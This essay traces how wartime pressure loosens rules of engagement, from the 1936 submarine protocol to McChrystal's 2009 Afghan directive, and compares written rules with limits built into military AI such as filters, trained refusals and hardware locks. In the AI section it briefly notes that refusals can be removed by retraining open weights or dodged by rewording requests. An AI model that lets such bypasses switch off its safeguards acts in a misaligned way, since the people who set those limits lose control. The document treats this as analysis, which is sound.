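# Wartime pressure to loosen rules of engagement, and what it suggests about limits built into military AI

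## What rules of engagement are, and what it means to build a limit into a machine

Rules of engagement are orders that tell a military force when, where, how and against whom it may use force. They are based on the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), the treaties and customary rules that bind every party to a war. A government may make its rules stricter than that law but not looser. Many governments make them stricter, and in wartime commanders who lose targets because of the extra restrictions, and soldiers who feel the restrictions put them in danger, press for looser rules.

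That pressure was public in March 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" while briefing reporters on Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Human Rights Watch (2026) objected the same day. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) points out that no competent military fights without such rules, so the dispute is over how strict they should be. Meanwhile, the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has been buying AI models from private companies, and those models come with limits, some in the contract and some in the software.

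### Law, policy and self-defence

The law of armed conflict sets the outer boundary. An attacker may target only enemy fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Even then, the attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, a test lawyers call proportionality. The law sets no number for "excessive". In an article on how armed forces draft their rules, Carswell finds that law of this kind is hard to turn into instructions a unit can use.

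Rules of engagement are that translation, with policy added. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference work for US Army lawyers, gives several reasons for going further than the law. A government may ban some targets or weapons to influence world opinion, or because the laws of the country hosting its troops require it. It may also fear that an aggressive move will provoke an opponent into fighting. Sometimes a commander only wants to restate a legal duty more firmly, for instance by forbidding damage to religious sites. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which four serving and retired officers wrote for any nation to use, adds that some states cap civilian harm below the level the law would accept.

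All of these extra restrictions are policy, so whoever issued them can withdraw them without breaking a treaty. Most disputes about loosening the rules are therefore about limits the law doesn't require.

The US standing rules, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in part under the Freedom of Information Act, give every unit commander a right and a duty to defend the unit against a "hostile act" (an attack) or "hostile intent" (the threat of an imminent one). Restrictions on the mission do not limit that right. A commander may limit how individual members of the unit defend themselves, but nobody may order the unit as a whole not to defend itself. Cole and colleagues note that some other countries let a higher authority limit unit self-defence too.

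Much then depends on where self-defence stops. Under the US definition, "imminent" does not have to mean immediate, and the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* acknowledges that the line between defending a unit and pursuing its mission is not always clear. A force that interprets hostile intent broadly gains freedom to shoot without any change to its written rules. The proper US authority can also grant this freedom openly by declaring an enemy group hostile. Troops may then attack the group's members for belonging to it, without waiting for them to do anything threatening.

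### From the Secretary of Defense to the soldier's card

The highest-level American rules of engagement are the standing rules, which the Secretary of Defense approves and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues. The June 2005 edition was still current when the Army's lawyers published their handbook in 2020. It is permissive, meaning that commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a rule restricts it or requires higher approval. Under the Sanremo handbook, commanders must instead assume that, beyond self-defence, they have no authority for an action the rules do not mention.

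Theatre rules sit below the standing rules. A combatant commander, the senior officer for a region such as the Middle East, adapts the standing rules to local threats and politics, and asks the Secretary for any permission the Secretary has withheld. The commander of a war may then add a tactical directive, an order on how to use force in that theatre, as General Stanley McChrystal did in Afghanistan in July 2009. Division, brigade and battalion commanders can add their own restrictions. Soldiers often receive the rules on a short card.

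Each level of command may tighten the rules it receives from above but may not loosen them. US commanders who tighten rules that the Secretary has approved must report this to the Secretary as soon as practicable. A soldier's complaint about "the rules" may therefore concern a restriction that a battalion added, which a general could remove without the Pentagon changing anything. Large loosenings come from the top, so a captain who finds the rules too tight can only ask for looser ones. Troops also object to rules that are complicated, change often or are poorly explained, and loosening the rules would not fix those problems.

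### One air strike, check by check

Suppose a drone crew has watched a house at the edge of a town for two days and believes that a mid-level enemy commander sleeps there. The strike is invented, but the checks on it come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the US manual for predicting harm to civilians, and from the model checklist in the Sanremo handbook.

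The crew must first identify the target. Rules can require that someone see him, or can accept a set number of other signs, such as thermal imaging or an intercepted call. Suppose the rules in this theatre require two independent kinds of evidence and the crew has only one, the signal from his phone. The crew cannot strike unless a commander lowers the requirement to one. That change is serious because, according to the manual, most incidents of unintended harm result from misidentifying the target. The crew must also check that the house is not on the no-strike list, which covers places such as hospitals, schools and mosques.

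Next an analyst estimates the harm to civilians. The analyst draws a margin around the house as wide as the distance at which the chosen weapon is dangerous. At the first three of the method's five levels, a person standing unprotected beyond that distance has less than a ten per cent chance of a serious wound. If no civilian building lies inside the margin, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. In this case a neighbour's home lies inside it, so the analyst tries to reduce the danger with a smaller bomb, a fuse that lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes, or an aim point on the far side of the house. When none of this is enough, the analyst moves to the fifth level and uses tables of population density to predict the number of casualties, which in this case is four.

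The analyst compares that prediction with a threshold set by the rules for each operation, which the US military called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the cut-off is three, someone more senior must decide whether to approve a strike predicted to kill four non-combatants. A strike can be unlawful even if it is within the cut-off or has senior approval. For example, four deaths may be excessive for killing a minor commander, even where the cut-off is ten.

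Strike authority is the rank or office that must approve a strike. A colonel in an operations centre might approve strikes below the cut-off, while requests above it could go to the regional commander, the Secretary of Defense or even the President. Lowering the required rank loosens the rules without altering the cut-off or the standard of identification, and outsiders can easily miss the change.

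If the commander's guards instead open fire on a US patrol in the lane outside, a strike on the same house with the same bomb becomes self-defence, which the estimation method does not restrict. The force used should still not exceed what a decisive response requires. A controller on the ground may make a quick verbal estimate, which the manual classes as a degraded form of the method with a higher risk of error.

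Defense Daily has traced the history of the cut-off value. US Central Command wanted a number agreed in advance after a military lawyer stopped a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on the first night of the Afghan war in 2001. The number was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against the Islamic State, it was zero for most targets until the Obama administration relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. The retired Air Force general David Deptula argued that a cut-off of zero was far stricter than the law required and prolonged the war, giving the enemy more time to commit atrocities. In 2018 the Pentagon dropped the values from its doctrine, saying they were neither effective nor useful.

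Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the coalition against the Islamic State, told Defense Daily that he used to wake General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a higher civilian casualty threshold, and that Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". The threshold may still have an effect, mostly by preventing strikes that nobody thinks worth a call in the middle of the night, which Gersten's count of requests would not include. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, says lower thresholds did go with less harm, though neither he nor Gersten had a controlled comparison.

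A threshold is also only as reliable as the estimate compared with it. In March 2017 a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted in the building, killing more than 100 civilians. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the estimation method does not account for secondary explosions. The cut-off values are no longer in use, but a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still includes the method.

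### Four places for a limit on an AI system

Every check in that strike depends on a person who reads a rule and obeys it. Some limits on AI work the same way. Others are engineered limits, which are built into the system so that the system itself blocks or refuses an action. A limit can be set in a contract, a software setting, the model's training or hardware, and different people control each one.

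A contract is the kind of limit most like a rule of engagement. The supplier's usage policy sets out what the customer may do with the model, but nothing in the machine stops a user who ignores it. Both sides must agree to any change, though a customer who can go to a competitor has considerable leverage. The Pentagon has pressed for "any lawful use" clauses, under which the supplier accepts every use the law permits. Google agreed to such terms in April 2026, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google's contract reportedly gives it no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. As in the US standing rules, whatever nobody has restricted is allowed by default. After signing, any restriction tighter than the law has to come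 from the military.

Software settings include filters and classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them. Whoever administers the system can change these settings, possibly within minutes. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment with classifiers that OpenAI itself operates and updates. According to Axios, OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over how its safeguards work, whereas Google has promised to change its own when the government asks. The two companies may use very similar filters but differ in who can have them loosened.

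A trained refusal is harder to switch off. The developer trains the model on examples until it tends to decline certain requests, and removing that tendency means training it again. Only someone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can do this. With a closed model that is normally the developer, and OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon models without safety training. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, any competent buyer can do it. Even without retraining, a user can sometimes get around a refusal by rewording the request.

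A hardware lock is a physical part that blocks an action until some condition is met, like the coded locks on US nuclear weapons. Changing it requires either the code or possession of the device and the skill to rebuild it, and doing so across a whole fleet could take months. OpenAI's deal contains a barrier somewhat like this. The company does not put its models on "edge devices", meaning computers at the point of use, such as those aboard a drone, where the models might guide an autonomous weapon. This keeps the models physically separate from the weapon, but OpenAI could remove that barrier by deciding to deploy them differently.

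Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports OpenAI's argument that this arrangement makes its limits more enforceable than contract terms alone. OpenAI is judging its own deal, but the technical point is sound, because a supplier that runs the filter can block a forbidden request, while one that has only a contract may never learn of it. The supplier could still switch the filter off if a large customer objected to it.

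### The inference, and five questions to put to it

The history of rules of engagement suggests that people who loosen written limits under the pressure of war will do the same to limits built into machines. Many of the same officials would be making the decision, and they could give the same reasons. But a general can raise a casualty cut-off over the telephone and cannot retrain a model that way. This rigidity might protect the limit, but it might also lead to its removal, because a commander who can't get an exception for one night has more reason to demand that the limit go altogether.

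Five questions make it possible to compare a tactical directive with a software filter.

1. **Who could change the limit?** The answer covers whoever had the formal authority and, for an engineered limit, whoever had the technical means. They may not be the same people.
2. **What reason did they give?** Danger to their own troops is a different reason from lost targets, and an enemy who ignores the limit is a different reason again.
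3. **How long did the limit last?** A rule that survives three years of fighting is evidence against the inference, even if someone repeals it in the fourth.
4. **What followed?** Civilian deaths, military losses and the course of the war all count. Since other things change at the same time as the rules, a fall or rise after a new order does not show by itself that the order caused it.
5. **Did the limit come back?** Officials can restore a written rule with a signature. An engineered limit may need the old software, a willing supplier and staff who remember how it worked.

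## The argument that limits the enemy ignores are unaffordable, from 1936 to 2025

A common argument for loosening a limit is that a country cannot safely keep a rule its enemy ignores. Hegseth has used a version of this argument against American rules of engagement, and people who want fewer limits on military AI apply it to foreign competitors. The argument is much older than either dispute. President Franklin Roosevelt allowed for it in his 1939 appeal against bombing cities, and five European governments relied on it in 2025 when they moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

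### The premises, and a sum with invented numbers

The argument has three premises.

1. Keeping the limit costs military advantage.
2. The enemy does not keep it.
3. A limit is worth its cost only when both sides keep it.

If all three claims are true, the country should drop the limit. People mostly argue about the first two, which concern the facts of a particular war. The third is a general claim, and it is false whenever restraint brings a large enough benefit and the enemy cannot take that benefit away.

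Suppose keeping a limit reduces a country's military advantage by *c*. It brings a benefit *s* whatever the enemy does, for example because local people pass on information or allies stay in the coalition. It brings a further benefit *r*, such as the safety of the country's own cities or decent treatment for its captured soldiers, only if the enemy keeps the limit too. The country's net gain is *s* − *c* if it alone keeps the limit, and *s* + *r* − *c* if both sides do. The numbers below are invented.

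| Kind of limit | *s* | *r* | *c* | Kept alone | Kept by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint pays regardless | 6 | 3 | 4 | +2 | +5 |
| The enemy's conduct decides | 2 | 5 | 4 | −2 | +3 |
| Restraint never pays | 1 | 3 | 9 | −8 | −5 |

The enemy's conduct determines whether a country should keep a limit only when *s* is below *c* and *s* + *r* is above it. Anyone who says "we can't keep this rule because they don't" assumes the limit is of that kind. If restraint is worthwhile whatever the enemy does, the country should keep the limit even against an enemy who breaks every rule. If restraint is never worthwhile, the country would drop the limit even against an enemy who obeyed every rule, so an official who cites the enemy's conduct is giving a reason that made no difference to the decision.

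The benefit *r* also matters only if the enemy's restraint depends on ours. If the enemy would spare our prisoners whatever we did, or would never spare them, its conduct gives us no reason to keep the limit.

Nobody can measure these quantities well, and the burdens and benefits fall on different people at different times. A platoon under fire feels *c* that afternoon, while *s* may come months later and somewhere else, so officers can underrate *s* in good faith.

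The sum also leaves out morality. Sagan (2017), in *The Changing Rules of War*, argues that soldiers should accept some risk to spare civilians even when doing so does not help win the war, and that their society should accept some risk of a longer war or of losing it. For anyone who agrees, a negative total is not enough to justify dropping a limit.

### Merchant ships

The 1936 London protocol put submarines under the same rules as surface warships. Under the text given in Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, a warship could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was suitable and land or another vessel was near. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed on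 6 November 1936, and Germany joined seventeen days later, according to the list of parties in the UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*.

This rule greatly limited submarines, which have no room for a merchant crew. In 1932, a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute had argued that a submarine could lawfully stop and search a merchant ship but not destroy it, because the submarine had nowhere to put the people on board.

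Germany wrote the London limits into its own rules for capturing ships, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*. The limits lasted about six weeks of war. On 1 October 1939, the British Admiralty announced that it had told merchant ships to ram German submarines if they could. British merchant ships were also reporting submarine positions to the navy, according to the later Nuremberg judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN. By 17 October, German submarines had orders to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning.

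Mallison and Mallison think merchant ships used in this way had become part of the naval war effort and were lawful targets. The diplomats had never agreed on a definition of a merchant ship. When an Italian delegate asked for one at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American Elihu Root replied that no term in international law was better understood. On this view, the submarine rule failed partly because it described a kind of private trader that was disappearing.

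The American case is more awkward because German submarine attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan* recounts that Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941. The order came only hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor and so looks like a response to it.

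Planning for unrestricted submarine warfare had begun earlier. Wisecup (2010), in *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Joel Holwitt's history of the decision, describes a March 1941 memorandum that recommended it. The Navy's General Board, a panel of senior advisers, rejected the memorandum, but Stark kept it. He knew the State Department would never consent, so he did not ask. He privately told Admiral Thomas Hart, commander of the Asiatic Fleet, what orders to expect. Holwitt found no document showing that the country's top civilian leaders took part in the decision.

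Japan depended on seaborne imports, and the U.S. Navy had strong reasons to attack them regardless of what Japanese submarines did. By the Navy's own reckoning, it probably never would have benefited from restraint. The attack on Pearl Harbor removed the political obstacle to an existing plan.

The protocol had nevertheless affected the US Navy in peacetime. Many submarine commanders believed that if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning, other navies would hunt them as pirates. They trained to fight fast warships and began the campaign against Japanese trade with few tactics designed for it.

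The Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, commander of the German submarines, had violated the protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning and by forbidding rescue, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches. The judgment on PHDN cites a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. It also cites Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. The protocol has no expiry date and has never been repealed.

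### Cities and gas

No treaty on aerial bombing was in force in 1939, so the only limits were those governments promised to observe. On 1 September Roosevelt (1939) asked the governments at war to declare that they would not bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided all their opponents observed the same rule. The British government (1939) welcomed the appeal in a joint declaration with France. Both countries said they would bomb only military objectives as long as their opponents did the same, according to a BBC report in the Macau Daily Times' *This day in history*.

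Germany had already broken the condition. In Hansard (1943), the record of the British Parliament, a minister says that German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September, two days before Hitler replied to Roosevelt. Britain could have declared itself released at once, but it held back from bombing the German interior for more than eight months. It stood to lose from an exchange of raids because it had a weak bomber force and a huge, exposed capital, and it wanted to keep American sympathy. In the terms of the sum, Britain still had some *r* to protect, because Germany was not yet bombing British cities, and American goodwill was part of *s*.

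Both benefits of British restraint shrank during 1940. On 15 May, the day after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, the British War Cabinet allowed attacks on industrial targets east of the Rhine. In late August German aircraft bombed London, apparently by mistake, and British aircraft raided Berlin the next night. Germany's mass attacks on London began on 7 September, after which restraint could no longer protect British cities.

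Retaliation only partly explains what followed. In August 1941 the Butt report, an official study of photographs, found that only about one in three of the British crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Bomber Command lost too many aircraft in daylight raids, so it had to fly at night, when it could not reliably find a factory. It could either bomb whole cities or stop its offensive against Germany, so restraint now meant a much greater military sacrifice. In February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to aim at the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. German raids killed more than 40,000 people in Britain during the Blitz of 1940–41, and Allied bombing went on to kill several hundred thousand civilians in Germany.

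The breakdown of limits on bombing cities also affected the war at sea. In September 1942 a German submarine, U-156, sank the troopship *Laconia*, which was carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners. The submarine's captain sent an uncoded radio call for help and promised not to attack ships that came. Other submarines joined the rescue and towed lifeboats towards Africa until an American aircraft bombed U-156. The next day Dönitz forbade his crews to rescue survivors. In the order, which Mallison and Mallison print, he told crews to be harsh and gave the bombing of women and children in German cities as the reason.

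Poison gas, by contrast, was almost entirely absent from the European battlefield in the same war, although all the main powers held large stocks and Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union had joined with reservations that let them use gas if an enemy used it first. The United States had not ratified the protocol, but Roosevelt announced in June 1943 that American forces would use gas only if the enemy did so first. When Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to study using gas on Germany, they advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate with gas.

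The victims of gas in those years were people who could not retaliate in kind. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it in China. That pattern fits very well with the argument that a country can't keep to limits its enemy ignores, since the threat of retaliation protected those who could make it. But gas also slowed the army that used it and depended on the wind, so commanders lost much less by giving it up than they would have by giving up area bombing. And in June 1942 Roosevelt threatened to retaliate if Japan kept using gas against China, but Japan continued and the United States never carried out the threat.

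### What the statistics add

A few famous examples cannot show how often the enemy's conduct matters. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, studied wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the 1991 Gulf War. He and his assistants scored how each side treated each opponent on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, gas and bombing. They rated how grave, frequent, deliberate and clearly illegal the violations were. Morrow combined gravity and frequency into a four-level scale of compliance. Of the 947 cases with evidence to score, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent noncompliance.

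Opponents tended to behave alike. In more than nine cases out of ten, their compliance on a subject differed by no more than one level, and the link was strongest where both had ratified the relevant treaty. Morrow estimates that once one side had broken a rule, the other had about a five-in-six chance of breaking it within five days. He found only seven cases in which one side chose to treat enemy wounded humanely while the other committed frequent major violations. The argument from unshared limits therefore describes how states behave quite well, since they seldom keep a treaty rule when their enemy flouts it.

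It is harder to establish how far the enemy's conduct causes the loosening. Each compliance score covers a whole war, so the scores don't show the order of provocation and reply. Morrow adjusts statistically for each side's influence on the other, but he warns that his equations fit the data loosely. Where both sides complied, he also can't tell whether they feared retaliation or each had its own reasons.

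*Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book by the law professor Chilton, gives the death rate in German camps in the Second World War as about 4 per cent for western prisoners and 57 per cent for Soviet ones. Morrow's explanation is that the western powers had ratified the prisoner treaty and the Soviet Union had not. Nazi racial ideology and German plans to starve the occupied east seem to explain the difference at least as well.

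Compliance depended about as much on the subject of the rule as on the enemy's behaviour. It was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on civilians, a difference of roughly one level on Morrow's scale. He attributes this to who can break the rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless commanders issue it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. When individuals break a rule against orders, the enemy may mistake the violations for policy and retaliate.

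Morrow also found little sign that states answered a violation on one subject with violations on another. This counts against the idea that breaking one rule leads to breaking the rest, and it makes the *Laconia* order look unusual. The daily risk of a first violation was highest at the start of a war, fell by more than half within a month, and was down to an eighth of its initial level after a year, which counts against the idea that rules steadily weaken as a war goes on. Some of the decline would appear even if no rule grew stronger, because the weakest rules break first and leave the stronger ones.

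A more pessimistic study, Valentino, Huth and Croco's *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), analysed the intentional killing of civilians in interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. It found no evidence that states which had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians, even when both sides were parties to the treaty. The kind of war mattered far more. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, counterinsurgencies, long wars and wars for expansive aims. To explain this pattern, the researchers argue that states attack civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or cripple war production.

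If the study is right, governments attack civilians mainly because of what they hope to gain, and an enemy's acceptance of the same treaty does little to stop them. But an enemy that has signed a treaty may still break it, so the study doesn't directly test how states respond to violations. Simmons (2010) raises a different objection in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*. The law might discourage a government from choosing a siege, and an analysis that treats strategy as a separate cause would miss that effect.

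Simmons also summarises a 2007 article by Morrow, whose main finding was that states retaliated more when the enemy's violation was clear and both sides had ratified the treaty. Ratification by itself did not improve conduct. In the 2009 chapters the result for clarity is weaker, and clarity makes no difference to the strength of the response once both sides have ratified.

### Reciprocity and reprisal in law

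The law of war used to rely more on reciprocity, which means keeping a limit only if the enemy does. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 applied only if every state in the war was a party, so a single state that had not joined could release all the others from their obligations. But the parties to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 undertook to respect them "in all circumstances". A state can normally suspend a treaty that another party has seriously breached, but the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people.

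The rules protecting prisoners still bind an army when its enemy breaks them, mostly because retaliation would harm captives who had no part in the crime. In trade, by contrast, stopping deliveries after a breach of contract puts the loss on the trader who cheated. Wartime accusations are also hard to check, so if a rule lapsed whenever one side believed the other had broken it, a rumour could be enough to end it. States owe these duties to all the other treaty parties as well, so two enemies cannot cancel them between themselves.

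The law still permits some reprisals, which are deliberate breaches meant to force an enemy who has broken the law to comply again. A lawful reprisal must be a last resort, follow a warning, be approved at a high level, be proportionate to the original violation and stop once the enemy complies. The Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against prisoners, the wounded and civilians under enemy control. Their First Additional Protocol of 1977 extends the ban to attacks on enemy civilians in general. The United States never ratified that protocol, and when Britain did so in 1998, it reserved a right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its own civilians. Lawyers still disagree about whether customary law forbids such reprisals for everyone.

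The best case for giving reciprocity a larger role begins with the fact that no police force above states enforces their agreements. Simmons describes the view, dominant in international relations, that such agreements last only while each party gains more by keeping them than by breaking them. Retaliation reduces what a party gains by breaking them. If one side promises never to retaliate, a ruthless enemy can break the rule unpunished, and can even exploit the other side's restraint by hiding fighters among civilians.

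The history of gas and Morrow's data support this. A survey experiment in Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* adds qualified support for the idea that democracies may comply when they expect reciprocity. Peeler's dissertation on reciprocity identifies many places where the Geneva Conventions still assume it. For example, parties must apply the Conventions to a state that has not joined only if that state accepts and applies them too. Peeler also examines how the United States used such provisions over prisoners in Vietnam and after 2001.

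This argument supports threatening to retaliate when the enemy can be deterred, but it only weakly supports repealing a limit, because the threat works only if restraint returns when the enemy complies. It also requires an enemy whose behaviour depends on ours. Insurgents who plant bombs in markets are unlikely to stop because a foreign army has lowered its cap on civilian deaths. With such an enemy *r* is close to zero, so its conduct can rarely be decisive, and the choice depends on whether *s* exceeds *c*. Sagan observes that in today's counterinsurgencies, often only the soldiers of powerful states try to follow the rules. They do so partly because they think it right and partly because they expect it to win over the population.

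A state must obey the law of war even when its enemy does not. That rule does not cover the extra restrictions that American rules of engagement add as policy, so a government may drop them because the enemy has no similar restrictions.

### Landmines in 2025

The parties to the 1997 Ottawa Convention promise never to use anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. Russia did not join and has used them heavily in Ukraine since 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, citing the military threat from Russia. Two weeks later Finland said it planned to leave too. All five gave formal notice that year. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the Baltic states were out by the end of December, and Finland and Poland were out early in 2026.

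The five countries had joined the treaty between 2003 and 2012 knowing that Russia was outside it, so this is a less clear example of the argument from unshared limits than it first appears. Russia still refused to share the limit, but a Russian invasion had become more likely, which made mines along a long land border more valuable. Their governments had come to believe that *c* was much higher than they had thought when they joined. Russian membership would have eased their fears only if they had trusted Russia to comply.

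Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the mine ban treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that if countries like his weakened their commitment, warring parties elsewhere would find it easier to use mines again. Discouraging that use is a benefit of the *s* kind, which Russia cannot remove by laying mines of its own. But Norway's border with Russia is short and in the far north, so restraint puts it at less of a disadvantage than it does Finland.

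The treaty also limits withdrawal in wartime, when pressure to leave is greatest. A country that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. The five governments withdrew while they were at peace. Ukraine was already at war when it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

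## The July 2009 directive in Afghanistan and its effect on civilian deaths

On 2 July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ordered his troops to hold back air strikes that the law of armed conflict would have allowed. The war was in its eighth year, and July became its deadliest month so far for American forces. The Taliban hid among civilians and showed no similar restraint. McChrystal tightened the rules anyway, mainly for a military reason. He believed that strikes that killed civilians were helping the Taliban win.

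### Azizabad and Farah

McChrystal's predecessor had already tried to reduce civilian deaths. On the night of 21 August 2008, an American gunship supported a raid on a Taliban commander in Azizabad, a village in the western province of Herat. The UN, the Afghan government and Afghanistan's human rights commission said between 78 and 92 civilians were killed. US investigators put the number at 33 and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, rejected claims of as many as 90 dead as "unsubstantiated".

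General David McKiernan, then in command, issued a revised tactical directive on 2 September. He asked leaders to be discriminating with air strikes and artillery, and to have Afghan forces search houses whenever possible. *Directive Aimed at Minimizing Civilian Casualties* (Garamone, 2008) reports McKiernan's estimate that about 90 per cent of the order re-emphasised existing procedures. McKiernan also said he relied more on aircraft because he had too few troops for so large a country. In January, NATO (2009) presented a further directive from him, with guidance on searching homes and using proportionate force against insurgents who hid among the population.

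McKiernan was still in command on 4 May 2009, when about 200 Afghan soldiers and police, with a few foreign advisers, ran into a large Taliban force near the village of Gerani in Farah province. A US Marine commander had advised the Afghans to take a few days to plan the operation. According to U.S. Central Command's (2009) summary of its investigation, Navy jets made four strikes in daylight while the ground commander watched, and killed no civilians. After sunset a B-1B bomber took over and made three more strikes.

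Before each of the three strikes, the bomber's crew saw a group of adults moving fast and evenly spaced in the dark, and the ground commander judged them to be Taliban. The first bombs hit a mosque that the Taliban were using as a command post, and probably killed only fighters. In the second strike, just after a helicopter had flown out the wounded, the crew dropped four bombs, two of them weighing 2,000 pounds, on a building more than a kilometre from friendly troops. In the third, they dropped one 2,000-pound bomb on a building that a group had entered while moving away from friendly forces. Neither the commander nor the crew could tell whether civilians were already inside either of the last two buildings.

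The investigators concluded that every strike was lawful, but that the B-1B strikes did not follow all of the commander's directive and that this failure probably caused the civilian deaths. The rules had been tightened, not loosened, before Farah, but the people bound by the directive applied only part of it under fire. The investigators asked for clearer guidance that would cover troops already in combat as well as planned attacks. They did not recommend cutting back close air support.

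Nobody established how many people died in the Farah airstrike. U.S. Central Command estimated about 26 civilians and at least 78 Taliban, and accepted that the civilian figure might be too low. UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, gives a figure of 64 civilians in its *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* (2010). Stars and Stripes' *CENTCOM proper guidance not adhered to in Farah airstrike* (2009) reports that the Afghan human rights commission counted 97, including 65 children and 21 women, and that an early Afghan government estimate was 140. Central Command praised the commission's inquiry as balanced and thorough but quoted its toll as 86, the number of women and children alone.

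The strike set off protests across the country, and Afghan legislators called for a complete ban on air strikes, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. to limit air power in Afghanistan* (2009). President Hamid Karzai made the issue part of his re-election campaign. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that civilian casualties were doing the United States "enormous harm". In this war, much of the political pressure on the commander was to tighten his rules of engagement.

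### The text of the directive

McChrystal took command on 15 June and signed his directive seventeen days later. *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross, contains the released parts. The exact conditions for bombing a house remain secret.

The central clause concerns close air support, which is air strikes called in to help troops fighting nearby. McChrystal told leaders at all levels to "scrutinize and limit" its use against residential compounds and other places where it was likely to kill civilians. Aircraft and artillery could hit a compound only under "very limited and prescribed conditions". Commanders had to weigh the gain from a strike against the civilian deaths it might cause. He believed such deaths made the mission harder in the long run.

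This clause dealt with the kind of strike most dangerous to civilians. In 2008, Human Rights Watch found that planned attacks in Afghanistan rarely killed civilians, and that high civilian tolls almost always came from rapid strikes, often in support of troops under attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan* (2010) quotes the finding.

The released text does not explicitly mention withdrawing from a fight. In the official account, *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*, Garamone (2009) writes that if Taliban fighters took cover in a compound, troops "can break contact and wait out the enemy" instead of calling for aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *New U.S. tactics said to reduce Afghan civilian deaths* describes an order to break off where artillery or air strikes would endanger civilians. A platoon leader with the option to withdraw would decide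 whether it was safe, while one under orders to withdraw might have to explain afterwards why he stayed.

A preview of the directive in *New Directive on Air Strikes* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) says that troops should assume civilians are present in any village where the Taliban have taken refuge, and should hold fire if in doubt. At Farah, the commander and the bomber crew had assumed that no civilians were present because they saw none, and went ahead with the bombing.

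McChrystal wanted only Afghan forces to enter Afghan houses, with the support of local authorities and with respect for local sensitivities about women. Foreign troops could not enter or fire on a mosque or any other religious or historical site except in self-defence. Afghan forces would carry out any other searches of these sites. These rules took away little firepower, but they made foreign units depend on Afghan partners, whom McChrystal thought too few and not yet ready to lead.

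The directive still allowed commanders to protect the lives of their troops in self-defence where they determined that "no other options" would effectively counter the threat. Those options are secret. The exception followed the US standing rules on unit self-defence, but it made bombing a house a last resort, so a unit that could get away safely would find it hard to justify calling in a bomb.

Much of the directive is about attitude. McChrystal wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation, so he expected troops to absorb his intent, "down to the most junior soldiers". This made the directive flexible but also meant two careful officers could read it differently.

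Colonel James Beissner, an F-15E pilot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that before the directive, a ground commander who asked for a bomb got one. Afterward, the commander, the air controller and the crew first discussed whether something else would work. One night they let three men run away from a US position because houses were close by and nobody could identify them. Pilots also flew low over Taliban fighters without firing, first at 5,000 feet and then, if necessary, at 500. This usually drove the fighters off.

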